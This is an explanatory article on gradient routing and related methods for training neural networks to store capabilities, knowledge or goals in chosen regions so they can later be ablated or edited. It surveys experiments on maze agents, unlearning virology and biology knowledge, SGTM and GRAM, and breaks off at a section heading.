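# Gradient routing: training neural networks to store capabilities and goals in known places

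## Why choose where a network stores a goal instead of looking for it afterwards?

Gradient routing is a way of training neural networks in which the developer decides beforehand which parts of the network will learn from which data. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler et al., 2024) introduced the method to collect a chosen capability or disposition in one region of the network, meaning a set of parameters, neurons or modules picked before training. A disposition is a tendency to act in a certain way or pursue a certain outcome, as distinct from the ability to do so. If the method succeeds, the result is called localization, and the developer knows where in the network to delete or change the capability or disposition later. More commonly, developers train the network first and then search it for whatever holds the goal.

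A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. Its parameters, or weights, are the numbers in those steps that stay the same from one input to the next, and its activations are the intermediate results, which change with the input. Training uses a loss, a number that measures how bad the output is on a given example. The gradient gives, for each parameter, the rate at which the loss would change if that parameter changed slightly. Training shifts the parameters a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over many examples. Ordinarily, each update applies to the whole network, and nothing in the procedure guarantees that a given capability or goal will be stored in its own part.

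Most current language models are Transformers, which are stacks of layers. Each layer contains an attention block, which moves information between positions in the text, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately. An MLP neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs, passes it through a simple nonlinear function and adds the result to what later layers receive. Agents often learn by reinforcement learning: the agent acts, the environment returns a reward, and training makes the rewarded actions more likely. The agent's policy is the resulting rule for choosing actions. An adapter is a small set of new parameters that developers add to a pretrained model and train, usually with the rest of the model fixed. Ablation means deleting a region of the network after training, or setting it to zero.

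### Retargeting and what it takes for granted

John Wentworth's online essay *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment: Just Retarget the Search* (2022) gives a very direct plan for using what developers find inside a network. Wentworth supposes that interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks, has become very good. He also assumes that the AI has formed an internal concept of something worth aiming at, such as human values, the user's intentions or corrigibility (roughly, willingness to accept correction), and that it contains a general-purpose search, a process that works out how to reach whatever target it is given. The developer finds the concept and the search, then rewires the search so that the concept becomes its target. In general, retargeting means editing a trained agent's internals to change what it pursues while keeping its competence.

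The plan is attractive because developers set the system's objective by hand, so inner alignment, the problem of getting a system to pursue the objective its developers chose, is no longer a separate problem. Choosing a good objective is still as hard as before. Wentworth did not think the plan was robust enough to try on a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target could be fatal. He also expected that developers would have to retarget the system repeatedly during training, and that they would probably have to build the target from the system's own internal concepts, since it might not already have a concept that matched.

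Commenters on Wentworth's post disputed the assumption about search. One argued that search takes a lot of computation, so training will favour rules of thumb, and that if a system compares ten plans, how it came up with those ten matters more than how it compares them. Another gave the example of the chess engine Stockfish, whose search could serve other goals but whose evaluation rules and endgame tables are useful only for winning. They would be little use for maximising the number of pawns it ever has. Wentworth answered that many shortcuts depend on the environment and hardly at all on the goal. In a maze, for example, straight-line distance is a useful guide wherever the destination is. His critic agreed that training could produce such a system, but still expected real ones to depend much more on habits specific to their training tasks.

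Leaving aside the details about search, retargeting works only if the trained network represents the goal internally, does so in few enough places for someone to find and edit them all, and changes its behaviour predictably when those places are edited.

### Evidence that goals and facts have a place

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, tested these assumptions on an actual goal. Alexander Matt Turner, later a co-author of the gradient routing paper, supervised the project. Other researchers had trained the network, which has 3.5 million parameters, by reinforcement learning to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always in the top-right five-by-five corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes towards the corner. Three distances measured in the maze predicted with 82.4%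 accuracy whether the agent would reach the cheese. Always guessing that it would was 71.4% accurate, so the choice between the two goals depended at least partly on the situation.

About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid that corresponds to the layout of the maze. The researchers inspected these channels and picked out 11 with high activations at the position of the cheese. They then replaced the activations in those 11 channels with ones from other mazes. This changed the agent's most likely move at the fork between cheese and corner in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect behaviour mostly, though not only, through the position of the cheese.

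A much smaller edit, setting one activation out of 32,768 (in channel 55) to +5.5, also often sent the agent to the corresponding part of the maze. To measure the effect, Mini and colleagues took the shortest path to each target square and computed the geometric mean of the probabilities of the correct moves, (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₜ)^(1/t) for a path of t steps. In 13-by-13 mazes without cheese, the average over all squares was 0.647 when they edited channel 55 alone and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels. Because these are per-step figures, an agent with a steady 0.695 chance of the right move would complete a ten-step path without a mistake less than 3% of the time, though it might still arrive by a detour. Squares far from the route to the top-right corner were harder to reach. Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than any edit, so the researchers inferred that the network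 had other cheese-tracking circuits they had not found.

Editing the 11 channels may also leave the agent's attraction to cheese unchanged. These channels carry the cheese's position, so the edit may instead alter where the agent perceives cheese. When Mini and colleagues subtracted the cheese signal from the activations, the agent often behaved just as it did when they hid the cheese, which is consistent with this explanation.

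Plans can also have a definite place in a network. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. They trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict a property from a network's activations, to predict which way the agent would later push a box off each square. A probe given only the activations at the matching position did almost as well as one also given the neighbouring positions. Altering these representations steered the agent. This is good evidence for local, editable plans, but the architecture encourages this, since the network's internal grid has the same shape as the board. The plan also appears in all three layers, and the goal of getting boxes onto targets never varies.

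Bayazit, Foroutan and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Knowledge-Critical Subnetworks in Pretrained Language Models*, looked for small sets of weights whose removal would suppress chosen facts and little else. They trained a mask over weights in the upper half of GPT-2 models to suppress the target facts, preserve behaviour on other facts and ordinary text, and remove few weights. In the smallest model, on facts from the lexical database WordNet, removing about 1.4% of the maskable weights raised perplexity on the target facts (a measure of how badly the model predicts them) by 591, from a base of 162. Perplexity on the other facts, used as controls, barely changed. Removing the same number of weights at random raised perplexity on the target facts by only 24.

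So a precise cut exists, but it is far from unique. When Bayazit and colleagues repeated the search for the same facts from different random starting points, the resulting sets of weights overlapped by only 3–4%. Removing three such sets together suppressed the facts several times more strongly than removing one, but also damaged some other knowledge. Each search seems to find one of many sets that would suffice. When the search selected whole neurons instead of individual weights, the sets overlapped more, but removing them did more damage to unrelated facts, possibly because single neurons serve several purposes.

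### Evidence that finding the place is not enough

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether knowing where a model stores a fact helps to change it. They used 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter language model, completes correctly. They located each fact with causal tracing, which adds noise to the subject of the sentence so that the model no longer predicts the answer, restores the original activations at one place, and measures how much of the answer's probability returns. Then they overwrote the fact at various layers with ROME, an editing method that makes a small change to one MLP weight matrix.

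The location found by tracing was nearly useless as a guide to where to edit. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in editing success, and adding the tracing result raised this only to 94.8%. At layer 6, ROME's default, edits worked slightly less well where tracing had found more of the fact. ROME's average scores were above 96% at every layer tested except the last. This is a problem for retargeting, because a successful edit doesn't prove that the editor has found where the network stores something. An editor who changes behaviour from one place may have left the original representation intact in another.

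Removal has a similar problem. Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small language model, to recognise names in text. They ranked its neurons by how strongly they responded to place names and deleted the top half. The model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 0.937 to 0.034. After two passes of retraining, the score was back to 0.915, and the concept had moved to earlier layers, often into neurons that had previously responded to something similar. Some recovery was likely because the retraining used the original task, but its speed suggests that much of what the model needed had survived. The ranking may also be unreliable, because in DistilGPT2, deleting the same number of neurons at random reduced performance more than deleting the supposed concept neurons.

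These experiments concern facts and concepts in older models, and goals in agents might behave differently. Three more recent studies of agents only partly support retargeting.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, had GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, move through grids towards a goal square. A nonlinear probe trained on the activations of a single layer labelled the goal square correctly 83–99% of the time, although it tended to mark neighbouring squares as well. The researchers then copied in activations from runs in which the goal or the agent was somewhere else. The model's choice of actions changed only when they did this in all layers at once, and only at certain positions in the text. They call these patching experiments preliminary, but the results so far suggest that the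 network represents the goal and that no small set of places controls it.

Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Represented but Not Used*, found that a language-model agent can represent which action is better and still choose a worse one. They trained probes on three agents, the largest with 32 billion parameters, to read off which available action was better. In a grid task, the probe was right while the agent chose wrongly in 34–58% of the states they examined; the reverse happened in under 2%. Pushing the activations along the direction the probe reads had weak and inconsistent effects on the agent's choice. A different direction, derived from how activations shift when the values of actions differ, worked more reliably, especially in later layers. In a simulated shopping task, it helped raise one model's average reward from 0.358 to 0.452. Editing activations can therefore improve an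 agent's choices, but the direction that best reveals an action's value may be the wrong one to push along.

*Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* (2025) is the closest attempt at Wentworth's plan. It reports preliminary research on an agent with about 5 million parameters that plays Craftax, a two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft. Probes for the agent's current goal did no better on its activations than on the raw observations, so there was no sign of an explicit goal representation. Steering with the probe directions also failed. Changing the weights worked better. The researcher fine-tuned copies of the agent on narrower rewards, such as hunting cows, and transplanted between 500 and 50,000 of the changed weights into the original, which then matched the fine-tuned copy at the new task. The author interprets this as strengthening goal-specific reflexes, and found no common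 set of "goal weights" that could be edited to give the agent an arbitrary new goal. The commenters who doubted that trained systems contain a single retargetable search would have expected roughly this result.

### The argument for building the location in

Gradient routing is meant to make the search unnecessary. The method, from Cloud and colleagues, masks or weights gradients according to the data, so that examples of a chosen kind update a chosen region of the network. They suggest that models may relearn pruned concepts so quickly because it is very hard to identify the exact subnetwork for a task after training. They also don't think developers need to understand the whole network, since controlling a few safety-critical properties might be enough.

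In a short talk, *Gradient Routing*, Turner (2024) gave another reason to care about location. Penalising a model whenever it shows an unwanted capability may teach it to stop showing the capability in those situations without losing it. With routing, he said, "We let it happen, but we try to control where it happens."

The argument holds only if training puts the goal in the region and nowhere else. If a second copy forms outside it, ablating the region leaves the agent with its goal, and an edit inside the region has to compete with the unedited copy. The many alternative subnetworks in GPT-2 suggest that ordinary training may well produce such redundancy by default. If useful skills end up in the region with the goal, deleting the region damages the agent. Developers also have to foresee the goal, because a disposition they didn't anticipate has no region, and they would still have to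 search for it.

How much a known location helps depends on the edit. To remove a disposition while keeping the rest of the agent working, an editor needs little more than the disposition's location, because ablating a region doesn't require understanding how the region encodes anything. Subtracting the cheese signal in the maze network was this kind of removal, at least in its effect on behaviour.

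Selecting means choosing among dispositions that training has already produced. Mini and colleagues drew their agent more strongly to the top-right corner by adding a vector to its activations, but subtracting it did not make the corner less attractive. The Craftax transplants are another example of selection. Cloud and colleagues also made selection possible in a gridworld agent by training separate modules for two destinations, so that they could switch one off.

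Rewriting gives a disposition a target that training never instilled, which Wentworth's plan requires. The single-activation edit in the maze comes closest to this because it could direct the agent to many different squares, but the new target was always a place in the maze, and the agent often failed to go there. If the target is stored in a known region, the editor knows where to make the change, but still has to know how the network encodes targets, and the rest of the network has to be able to pursue the new one.

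## How does gradient routing work, and how do other modular designs differ?

Gradient routing changes backpropagation, the part of training that computes the gradient. Backpropagation works back through the network from the loss. For each intermediate value, it adds up the value's effects on the loss through everything computed from that value. Gradient routing multiplies each effect by a weight that the developer chooses, which can differ between training examples.

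### The routed derivative

Cloud and colleagues treat the network and its loss as a graph. The nodes are the computed values, and an edge runs from each value to every value that depends on it directly. For a training example zᵢ, they define the routed derivative of the loss L with respect to a node v as

∂̃L(zᵢ)/∂̃v = Σ αᵢ(v,u) · ∂̃L(zᵢ)/∂̃u · ∂u(zᵢ)/∂v

The sum runs over the children of v, meaning every node u that takes v as a direct input. The last factor, ∂u(zᵢ)/∂v, is the ordinary derivative, which measures how fast u changes with v on this example. The middle factor is the routed derivative at u. It is already known because the calculation moves backwards from the loss, where the routed derivative is 1. The weight αᵢ(v,u) belongs to the edge from v to u and to example i. If every weight is 1, the formula is ordinary backpropagation. A weight of 0 blocks the gradient along that edge,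 and a weight between 0 and 1 weakens it. A negative weight reverses the gradient, so its contribution to the update moves the parameters behind that edge towards a higher loss on that example.

Nobody sets a weight for every edge and every example. Cloud and colleagues usually sort the data into a few groups, such as forget data (examples of what the final model should lack) and retain data (examples of what it should keep). Each group gets one mask, mostly of ones and zeros, over the outputs of a few layers. In PyTorch, a common programming library for neural networks, the masking takes one line:

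```
x = mask * act + (1 - mask) * act.detach()
```

Here `act` is a layer's output and `mask` holds the weights. The function `detach()` returns the same numbers but makes the software treat them as constants when it computes gradients. In the forward pass, the two terms add up to `act` whatever the mask is, so the next layer's input is unchanged. In the backward pass, only the first term has a derivative, so the line multiplies the gradient by the mask.

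Gradient routing changes only which parameters training updates in response to an error. The forward pass (the calculation from input to output) and the loss stay the same, so the chosen region still contributes to every prediction, and training favours the same outputs as before.

### Masking activations or masking parameters

The line of code above masks gradients at the activations. Developers can instead mask the gradients of the parameters, and an MLP shows why the choice matters. The MLP's up-projection matrix computes its neurons from its input, and its down-projection matrix carries the neurons' outputs to the rest of the network. Suppose a developer wants forget data to update only the neurons in a chosen region, and so sets the activation gradients of all the other neurons to zero.

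The up-projection weights that feed those other neurons stop updating, as intended. But earlier layers also affect the loss through those neurons, and the mask removes that path from the earlier layers' gradients. The earlier layers then update as if the masked neurons' outputs could not change, when they do, so the step can have the wrong size or direction. The mask also doesn't stop the down-projection weights from learning from forget data. Each weight's gradient depends on its neuron's activation and the gradient arriving from later layers, and the mask changes neither.

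With parameter masking, the developer computes all gradients normally and then, just before the update, sets the gradients for parameters outside the region to zero. The remaining gradients are the same ones ordinary training would have used, and the mask can also cover the down-projection. A small practical drawback is that forget data need their own batch or backward pass, because software normally sums parameter gradients over the whole batch. Activation masks avoid this because they can differ between examples in the same batch.

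Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, built their variant of gradient routing, SGTM, on parameter masking. They compared it with the original activation masking by trying to remove biology knowledge from models trained on Wikipedia. The model trained with activation masking finished with losses similar to those that a model trained without the biology articles had reached a fifth of the way through training. Part of that gap may be because the original method also left some layers unmasked. A narrower test supports the point about leakage. When Shilov and colleagues left only the down-projections unmasked in SGTM, the model did better on the knowledge they wanted to keep, but the overall trade-off between keeping and removing knowledge got worse.

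### Absorption

A developer who can label examples well enough to route them could also just delete them, which is data filtering. The main argument for routing is that labels are incomplete. Some examples of the unwanted kind will have no label, and a model trained on filtered data will learn from those without restriction. Cloud and colleagues propose that routing can still work in this situation because of an effect they call absorption:

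1. Routing the labelled examples to a region creates features there that are useful for a broader task.
2. These features take part in the network's predictions on related, unlabelled examples and reduce its errors on them.
3. With less error left to correct, the rest of the network does not learn the same features.

To illustrate with a calculation, suppose the model is f(x) = (a + b)x, where b is the region and a is the rest of the network. Both parameters start at 0. Every example has x = 1 and a target of 1, the loss is half the squared error, and the learning rate is 0.5. Each update therefore adds half the remaining error to every parameter it changes. Labelled examples update only b, and unlabelled examples update both.

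| Example | Error before the update | a afterwards | b afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Labelled | 0.5 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Unlabelled | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.875 |

Deleting b leaves an output of 0.125. If the developer had instead filtered out the two labelled examples and trained both parameters on the unlabelled one, each parameter would have risen to 0.5 and the model would have output 1. It would have learned the task completely from the one example the filter missed.

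The order of the examples matters. If the unlabelled example comes first, a and b both reach 0.5 and the error is already zero. The labelled examples then change nothing, and deleting b leaves half of the capability in place. In real training, labelled and unlabelled examples arrive mixed together, so absorption depends on the region learning faster than the other parameters. The toy model also favours the hypothesis by making a and b interchangeable. In a real network, what the region learns from labelled examples may help little with the unlabelled ones, and the other parameters will then still have an error to correct.

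### Two demonstrations

In their simplest experiment, Cloud and colleagues trained an autoencoder on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The autoencoder compressed each image into a code of 32 numbers and rebuilt the image from that code. The researchers routed digits 0–4 to one half of the code and digits 5–9 to the other, while a single decoder used the whole code to rebuild every digit.

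To check the split, they trained two extra decoders, called certificates, each of which received only one half of the code. Training the certificates did not affect the code. If the main decoder can rebuild a digit but a certificate cannot, that is evidence that the certificate's half lacks the information. The certificate for the 5–9 half had an average error per pixel of 0.08–0.09 on digits 5–9 and 0.31–0.33 on digits 0–4, for which it produced nearly the same image every time.

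Routing itself doesn't change the loss, but this demonstration also needed a change to the loss. An autoencoder trained on only five of the digits still produces codes from which a decoder can rebuild the other five, presumably because digits share so many strokes. Cloud and colleagues therefore added an L1 penalty, which grows with the total absolute size of the numbers in the code and so discourages the network from storing information it doesn't need. The penalty may even explain much of the split, because separate autoencoders trained on the two groups of digits with a strong L1 penalty also learned split codes. In a harder version, the researchers let digits 0–4 update the whole code and restricted only digits 5–9. They still got a split after strengthening the penalty on the half meant for 5–9.

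The other demonstration uses a language model with 303 million parameters and 20 layers. The layers of a Transformer pass information through the residual stream, a long list of numbers at each position in the text that every layer reads and adds to. Cloud and colleagues chose one token (a word or piece of a word), "_California", where the underscore stands for a space. Wherever this was the next token to predict, they blocked the gradients in layers 6 to 18 to every entry of the residual stream except one.

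After training, the researchers looked for the tokens whose output vectors, which the model uses to score possible next tokens, aligned most closely with that entry. "_California" ranked first, followed closely by Oregon, Colorado, Texas, Florida, Arizona and Sacramento, none of which they had routed. Adding a single number to the entry while the model was writing steered its text towards California.

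This is consistent with absorption, since the label covered one token and the entry came to represent something wider. But language models tend to give similar words similar output vectors, so some of the other state names might have appeared on the list without absorption. The model may also store more about California elsewhere, which the steering result doesn't rule out. To rule it out, the researchers would have had to delete the entry and measure what the model still knew.

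### Domain experts, and why they do not absorb

Developers were building modules with known contents before gradient routing. In *DEMix Layers* (2021), Gururangan, Lewis and colleagues replaced every MLP in a Transformer with eight parallel ones, called experts. Each expert handled one kind of text, such as court opinions, medical papers or Reddit comments. During training, a document's source determined which expert processed it, and the other seven did not run. After training, a developer can add experts, remove them or combine their predictions.

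In DEMix, as in gradient routing, the user specifies what each module contains. Unlike gradient routing, DEMix also controls which parameters run, not just which ones learn. DEMix worked well for ordinary language modelling. With 125 million parameters per processor, combining experts lowered perplexity from 20.6 to 17.8. At 1.3 billion the gain was smaller, from 13.8 to 13.4, and Gururangan and colleagues got the same 13.4 from an ordinary model by balancing its training data and labelling each text with its domain. The largest DEMix model also had 7 billion parameters in total, though it used only some of them on any one document.

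Absorption requires the region to contribute to predictions on unlabelled examples, but a DEMix expert contributes only to predictions on documents assigned to it. A DEMix version of the toy model would process the unlabelled example with *a* alone. Whatever the value of *b*, the output would be 0 and the error 1, so *a* would rise to 0.5, and more unlabelled examples would bring it close to 1. In the routed model, *a* would stay at 0.125 after further unlabelled examples, because the two parameters together already give the right answer.

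Cloud and colleagues found this failure in a DEMix model they trained on children's stories, with one expert for stories that mention forests or trees and another for everything else. Deleting the forest expert removed the model's ability to predict forest stories only when they had labelled every forest story. When some labels were missing, deleting the expert improved predictions on forest stories, because the remaining expert had learned from the unlabelled ones and from far more text overall.

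### Modularity without named contents

Other methods encourage a network to form separable parts but leave training to decide what goes in them. Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, control the connections between groups of neurons. They divide the neurons on both sides of a weight matrix W into clusters and define its clusterability as

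C = (sum of Wᵢⱼ² over pairs i, j in the same cluster) / (sum of Wᵢⱼ² over all pairs)

where Wᵢⱼ is the weight connecting neuron i to neuron j. If C is 1, the clusters do not interact at all in that matrix. With two equal clusters, chance gives 0.5, and an image classifier trained in the ordinary way reached only about 0.6 even when an algorithm looked for a good division. Golechha and colleagues therefore subtract a multiple of C from the training loss, which rewards the network for keeping its large weights inside clusters. The developer picks the number of clusters, four in most of their experiments, and has no say in what each one does.

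Separating the clusters did not make them specialise. In a classifier for ten kinds of object, one cluster was necessary and sufficient for recognising trucks, but clusters in an ordinary network also specialised in particular objects. In the language models GPT-2 and Pythia, a single cluster could rarely predict correctly on its own, with or without the extra term in the loss. The method did produce smaller circuits, which are the parts of a network that carry out particular tasks. On average, the ordinary object classifier needed 61% more parameters per class. Smaller circuits would help someone searching for a goal, but there is no reason to expect the goal to be confined to one cluster.

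In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI limit the number of connections in a model. They trained small Transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero after every update. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks and, for each, trained a mask to find the smallest circuit that could still do it. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar loss. The circuit for closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark has nine connections. One neuron in it detects quotation marks, another distinguishes single from double, and an attention head copies the answer forward.

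A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), reports that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights can be explained individually, unlike in ordinary models. This could help with editing by showing how the network encodes what it has stored, which routing does not show. But developers still have to search for the circuit after training. Sparse models are also very inefficient to train and run. Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models, and had trouble keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

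### Memorization sinks and NULLs

Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025), in *Memorization Sinks*, wanted to isolate text a model has memorised word for word. They first tried a form of gradient masking in which repeated passages updated only one set of neurons and all other text updated only the rest. The model learned general language more slowly than an ordinary one, because the repeated passages didn't update its general neurons. Deleting the memorisation neurons then made the model even worse.

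The first of these problems arises because the division is stricter than gradient routing requires. Cloud and colleagues usually let retain data update the whole network, as unlabelled examples do in the toy model. The damage from deletion is harder to avoid. Ghosal and colleagues attribute it to co-adaptation: because the memorisation neurons are active in the forward pass, the other neurons learn to rely on them. This is the same process as absorption. In the toy model, a stopped at 0.125 because b was supplying most of the answer. Absorption is useful if the developer wants to remove the answer, but harmful if the rest of the network needed to learn it. SGTM deals with this by switching the region off during training on some of the text known to be harmless, so the rest of the network learns to work without that region.

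Memorization sinks also rely on switching neurons off. In the small-scale experiments, 70% of the neurons in each MLP were always active. The rest were sinks, and each passage activated a fixed subset of them, determined by its identification number. The shared neurons learn from every passage, but updates from other text keep overwriting what is specific to any one of them. A passage's sinks are active less often, so they are overwritten less and retain what is specific to that passage. This happens without anyone specifying what counts as memorisation. In models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, removing the sinks closed at least half of the gap between the loss on repeated passages and the loss on new text, without harming general performance. The method still worked when up to 10% of repetitions had wrong identification numbers, but it isolated much less at 50%.

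The successor, described in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2026), makes each source of text separately removable. In these models, called NULLs, the name of a source seeds a random choice of sinks. The researchers trained a 1-billion-parameter model on Wikipedia and treated each of about 6 million articles as a source. Each layer had 500 shared neurons and 8,000 sinks, and each article used 100 of the sinks. On average, a sink serves about 75,000 articles, but two articles share only one or two sinks per layer, so an article is identified by its combination of sinks.

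Ghosal and colleagues made the model forget an article by running it with the sinks of the most similar other article instead of the article's own. The model mostly lost the facts that appeared only in the forgotten article and kept those that other articles also mentioned, much like a model retrained without the article. In another test, they treated the seven Harry Potter books as one source. With that source's sinks off, the model regained the knowledge through further training on some of the text no faster than a model that had never seen the books learned it. When a standard unlearning method was applied to an ordinary model, the knowledge returned within ten training steps.

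The user of a NULLs model names a source, and training determines which information is specific to that source. This is better suited to copyright and privacy requests than to goals. If many sources encourage the same disposition, the mechanism should store it in the shared neurons, which no one can switch off without disabling the model. A developer could group all the text that teaches the disposition into one source, as with the Harry Potter books. But any such text left out of the group would activate other sinks, so the group's own sinks could do little to absorb what that text teaches, for the same reason that a DEMix expert cannot.

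## Does localization survive larger models, missing labels and entangled knowledge?

In most tests of gradient routing, researchers try to remove knowledge, such as virology, because they can compare the result with a model that never saw the relevant text. When labels are complete, data filtering produces that model. To be worth using, routing has to remove knowledge nearly as well as filtering when labels are complete and better than filtering when they are not, without making the model much worse at everything else.

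### Expand, Route, Ablate

Cloud and colleagues made the first such comparison in 2024, on a 28-million-parameter model trained on the same children's stories as their DEMix model. The forget data were again the stories that mention forests or trees, about a fifth of the total. The researchers called their procedure Expand, Route, Ablate. They added new neurons to some layers and, on chosen tokens in the forget stories, lowered the learning rate of those layers' original neurons, sometimes below zero, so that the new neurons did most of the learning. After training, they deleted the new neurons and briefly fine-tuned the model on retain data to repair the damage.

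The researchers compared Expand, Route, Ablate with data filtering and with representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), a standard method that fine-tunes a trained model to corrupt its internal representations of the forget data. Whenever some forget stories had no label, Expand, Route, Ablate raised the loss on forget stories more than either alternative, and that loss was still the highest after the researchers retrained each model on 64 forget stories. With complete labels, filtering kept the loss on forget stories highest after retraining, and Expand, Route, Ablate did no better than RMU once the researchers corrected for the general damage that Expand, Route, Ablate did to the model. That damage was large, and the more data they routed, the worse the model became at the stories it was supposed to keep.

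In their larger test, the researchers used a model with 0.7 billion parameters and routed 20 virology-related tokens, such as "virus", "RNA" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Ablating these neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on virology text and by 1.94 on general web text, so they were evidently important for more than virology. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on general text for 32 steps and retrained it on two virology passages for 20 steps. Afterwards, the loss was 0.182 above its original level on virology text and 0.032 above it on general text. Leaving the 20 routed tokens out of the calculation barely changed the virology figure (0.171), so ablation had done more than make those words less likely.

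A reader objected online that the two kinds of retraining weren't comparable, since the model had seen 32 different general examples but only two virology ones, ten times each. The researchers agreed and ran the test again, this time retraining on samples of the original training mix, which included some virology. They repeated it 12 times with different data. The general loss returned almost to its old level, while the virology loss stayed about 0.1 above its old level. This effect is smaller than the one they first reported, but it's better evidence that virology was harder to relearn.

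### SGTM and the price of keeping knowledge apart

SGTM, the variant from Shilov and colleagues that masks parameter gradients, sorts the training data into three classes. Text that a classifier confidently labels as forget data updates only the chosen region. Text that it confidently labels as harmless trains the rest of the model with that region switched off. Everything else is unlabelled and updates the whole network as usual.

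Shilov and colleagues' main model had 254 million parameters and learned from 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia. The forget data were biology articles, 3.7% of the tokens, and the region was one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP neurons in each layer. They compared SGTM with a weak filter, which removed only the biology articles, and a strict filter, which also removed medicine, chemistry and earth science. They converted each final loss into a compute penalty, where 5% means that an ordinary model reaches the same loss with 5% less computation.

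On biology, the penalty was 99% for SGTM and 95–96% for the two filters, so all three removed most of what the model would have learned. On general topics such as history and culture, SGTM's penalty was 5–6%, while the filtered models did better than the ordinary one because they used the saved computation to train on more general text. On medicine, chemistry and earth science, SGTM's penalty was 38%, between the weak filter's 7% and the strict filter's 67%.

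SGTM also made biology slow to relearn. Shilov and colleagues fine-tuned each model on a mixture of biology and other text until it matched the ordinary model's biology loss. This took 92 million biology tokens after SGTM, 92 million after strict filtering and 85 million after weak filtering, but only 13 million after RMU. Because a model might relearn slowly just from being worse in general, they repeated the test with filtered models whose training they had stopped early, at the same general loss as SGTM. The SGTM model then took about as long to relearn biology as the weakly filtered one. Its biology loss fell faster at first, though, which suggests that some of the knowledge was only shallowly removed.

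To measure how much unlabelled forget data teaches the rest of the network, Shilov and colleagues trained smaller models on children's stories in English and Spanish and tried to remove the Spanish. They define leakage as the number of Spanish tokens an ordinary model would need to match the Spanish that remains, divided by the number of unlabelled Spanish tokens in training. In one run, the model saw 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens but knew only as much Spanish as an ordinary model learns from 965,000, a leakage of 0.7%. Filtering has a leakage of 100% by definition. Their method's leakage fell steadily as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters, and in the largest model it stayed below 2% even when 40% of the Spanish had no label.

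This is the clearest evidence that routing can improve with scale, but the models are tiny. English and Spanish also share few words, so they are probably easier to separate than two branches of biology.

### GRAM and the compute ratio

Filtering the training data produces one model per training run. A company that wanted to offer virology knowledge to vetted laboratories and withhold it from everyone else would have to train two models, plus another for each further combination of topics. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues designed gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM) to get all these versions from one run (*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, 2026). They did the work at AE Studio in collaboration with Anthropic.

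Each MLP in a GRAM model has a large core, which is always active, and one small auxiliary module for each restricted domain, such as virology. On virology text, the core and the virology module both run. The module always learns from the text, but the shared parameters learn from it only some of the time (half the time in the main experiment). On general text, the core runs and learns, and a randomly chosen module is occasionally active too, so that the core learns to work both with and without modules. After training, the developer switches modules on or off for each user.

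To compare domains and model sizes, Roland and colleagues use the compute ratio:

CR(M, D) = L⁻¹(ℓ(M, D)) / L⁻¹(ℓ(B, D))

Here ℓ(M, D) is the loss of model M on dataset D, and B is the baseline, an ordinary Transformer trained on all the data. L(s) = A(s + s₀)^(−α) is a curve fitted to the baseline's loss on D after s training steps. Its inverse, L⁻¹(ℓ) = (A/ℓ)^(1/α) − s₀, converts a loss to a number of steps. If the baseline trained for 10,000 steps and the ablated model predicts virology text as well as the baseline did after 6,000, the compute ratio is 0.6. The ideal ratio is at least 1 for knowledge to keep and 0 for knowledge to remove. No method gets near 0, because a model trained on English can predict much of any English text. In a test on children's stories, models trained without a topic still scored 0.78 on it, and GRAM scored 0.77. On the core stories, GRAM scored 0.94 and filtering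 scored 0.96.

The more realistic test used models with 800 million parameters, trained on 16 billion tokens of web text, code and scientific papers, plus about 40 million tokens each of virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and code in the programming language Lisp. GRAM's results were close to filtering's on both kept and removed domains, and it needed one training run instead of five. Roland and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on about half a million tokens from a removed domain. GRAM and filtering resisted this retraining about equally well, while MaxEnt, an unlearning method applied to a finished model, lost most of its effect.

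Roland and colleagues repeated the comparison at seven sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, increasing the data along with the model. GRAM stayed close to filtering throughout, and for both methods the compute ratio on removed domains fell as the models grew. The researchers attribute this to small models mostly learning general features of language, which help on every topic, while larger ones learn more domain-specific material that they can't pick up from other text. However, they also report that the bigger models are still better in absolute terms at the topics they are supposed to lack. A falling ratio means that a model is further behind its unrestricted counterpart, not that it is less dangerous. The two largest sizes were each trained only once, and at 5 billion parameters GRAM's score on retained virology jumped, probably because the researchers had changed how they combined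 gradients from different batches.

### Does modular training cost too much?

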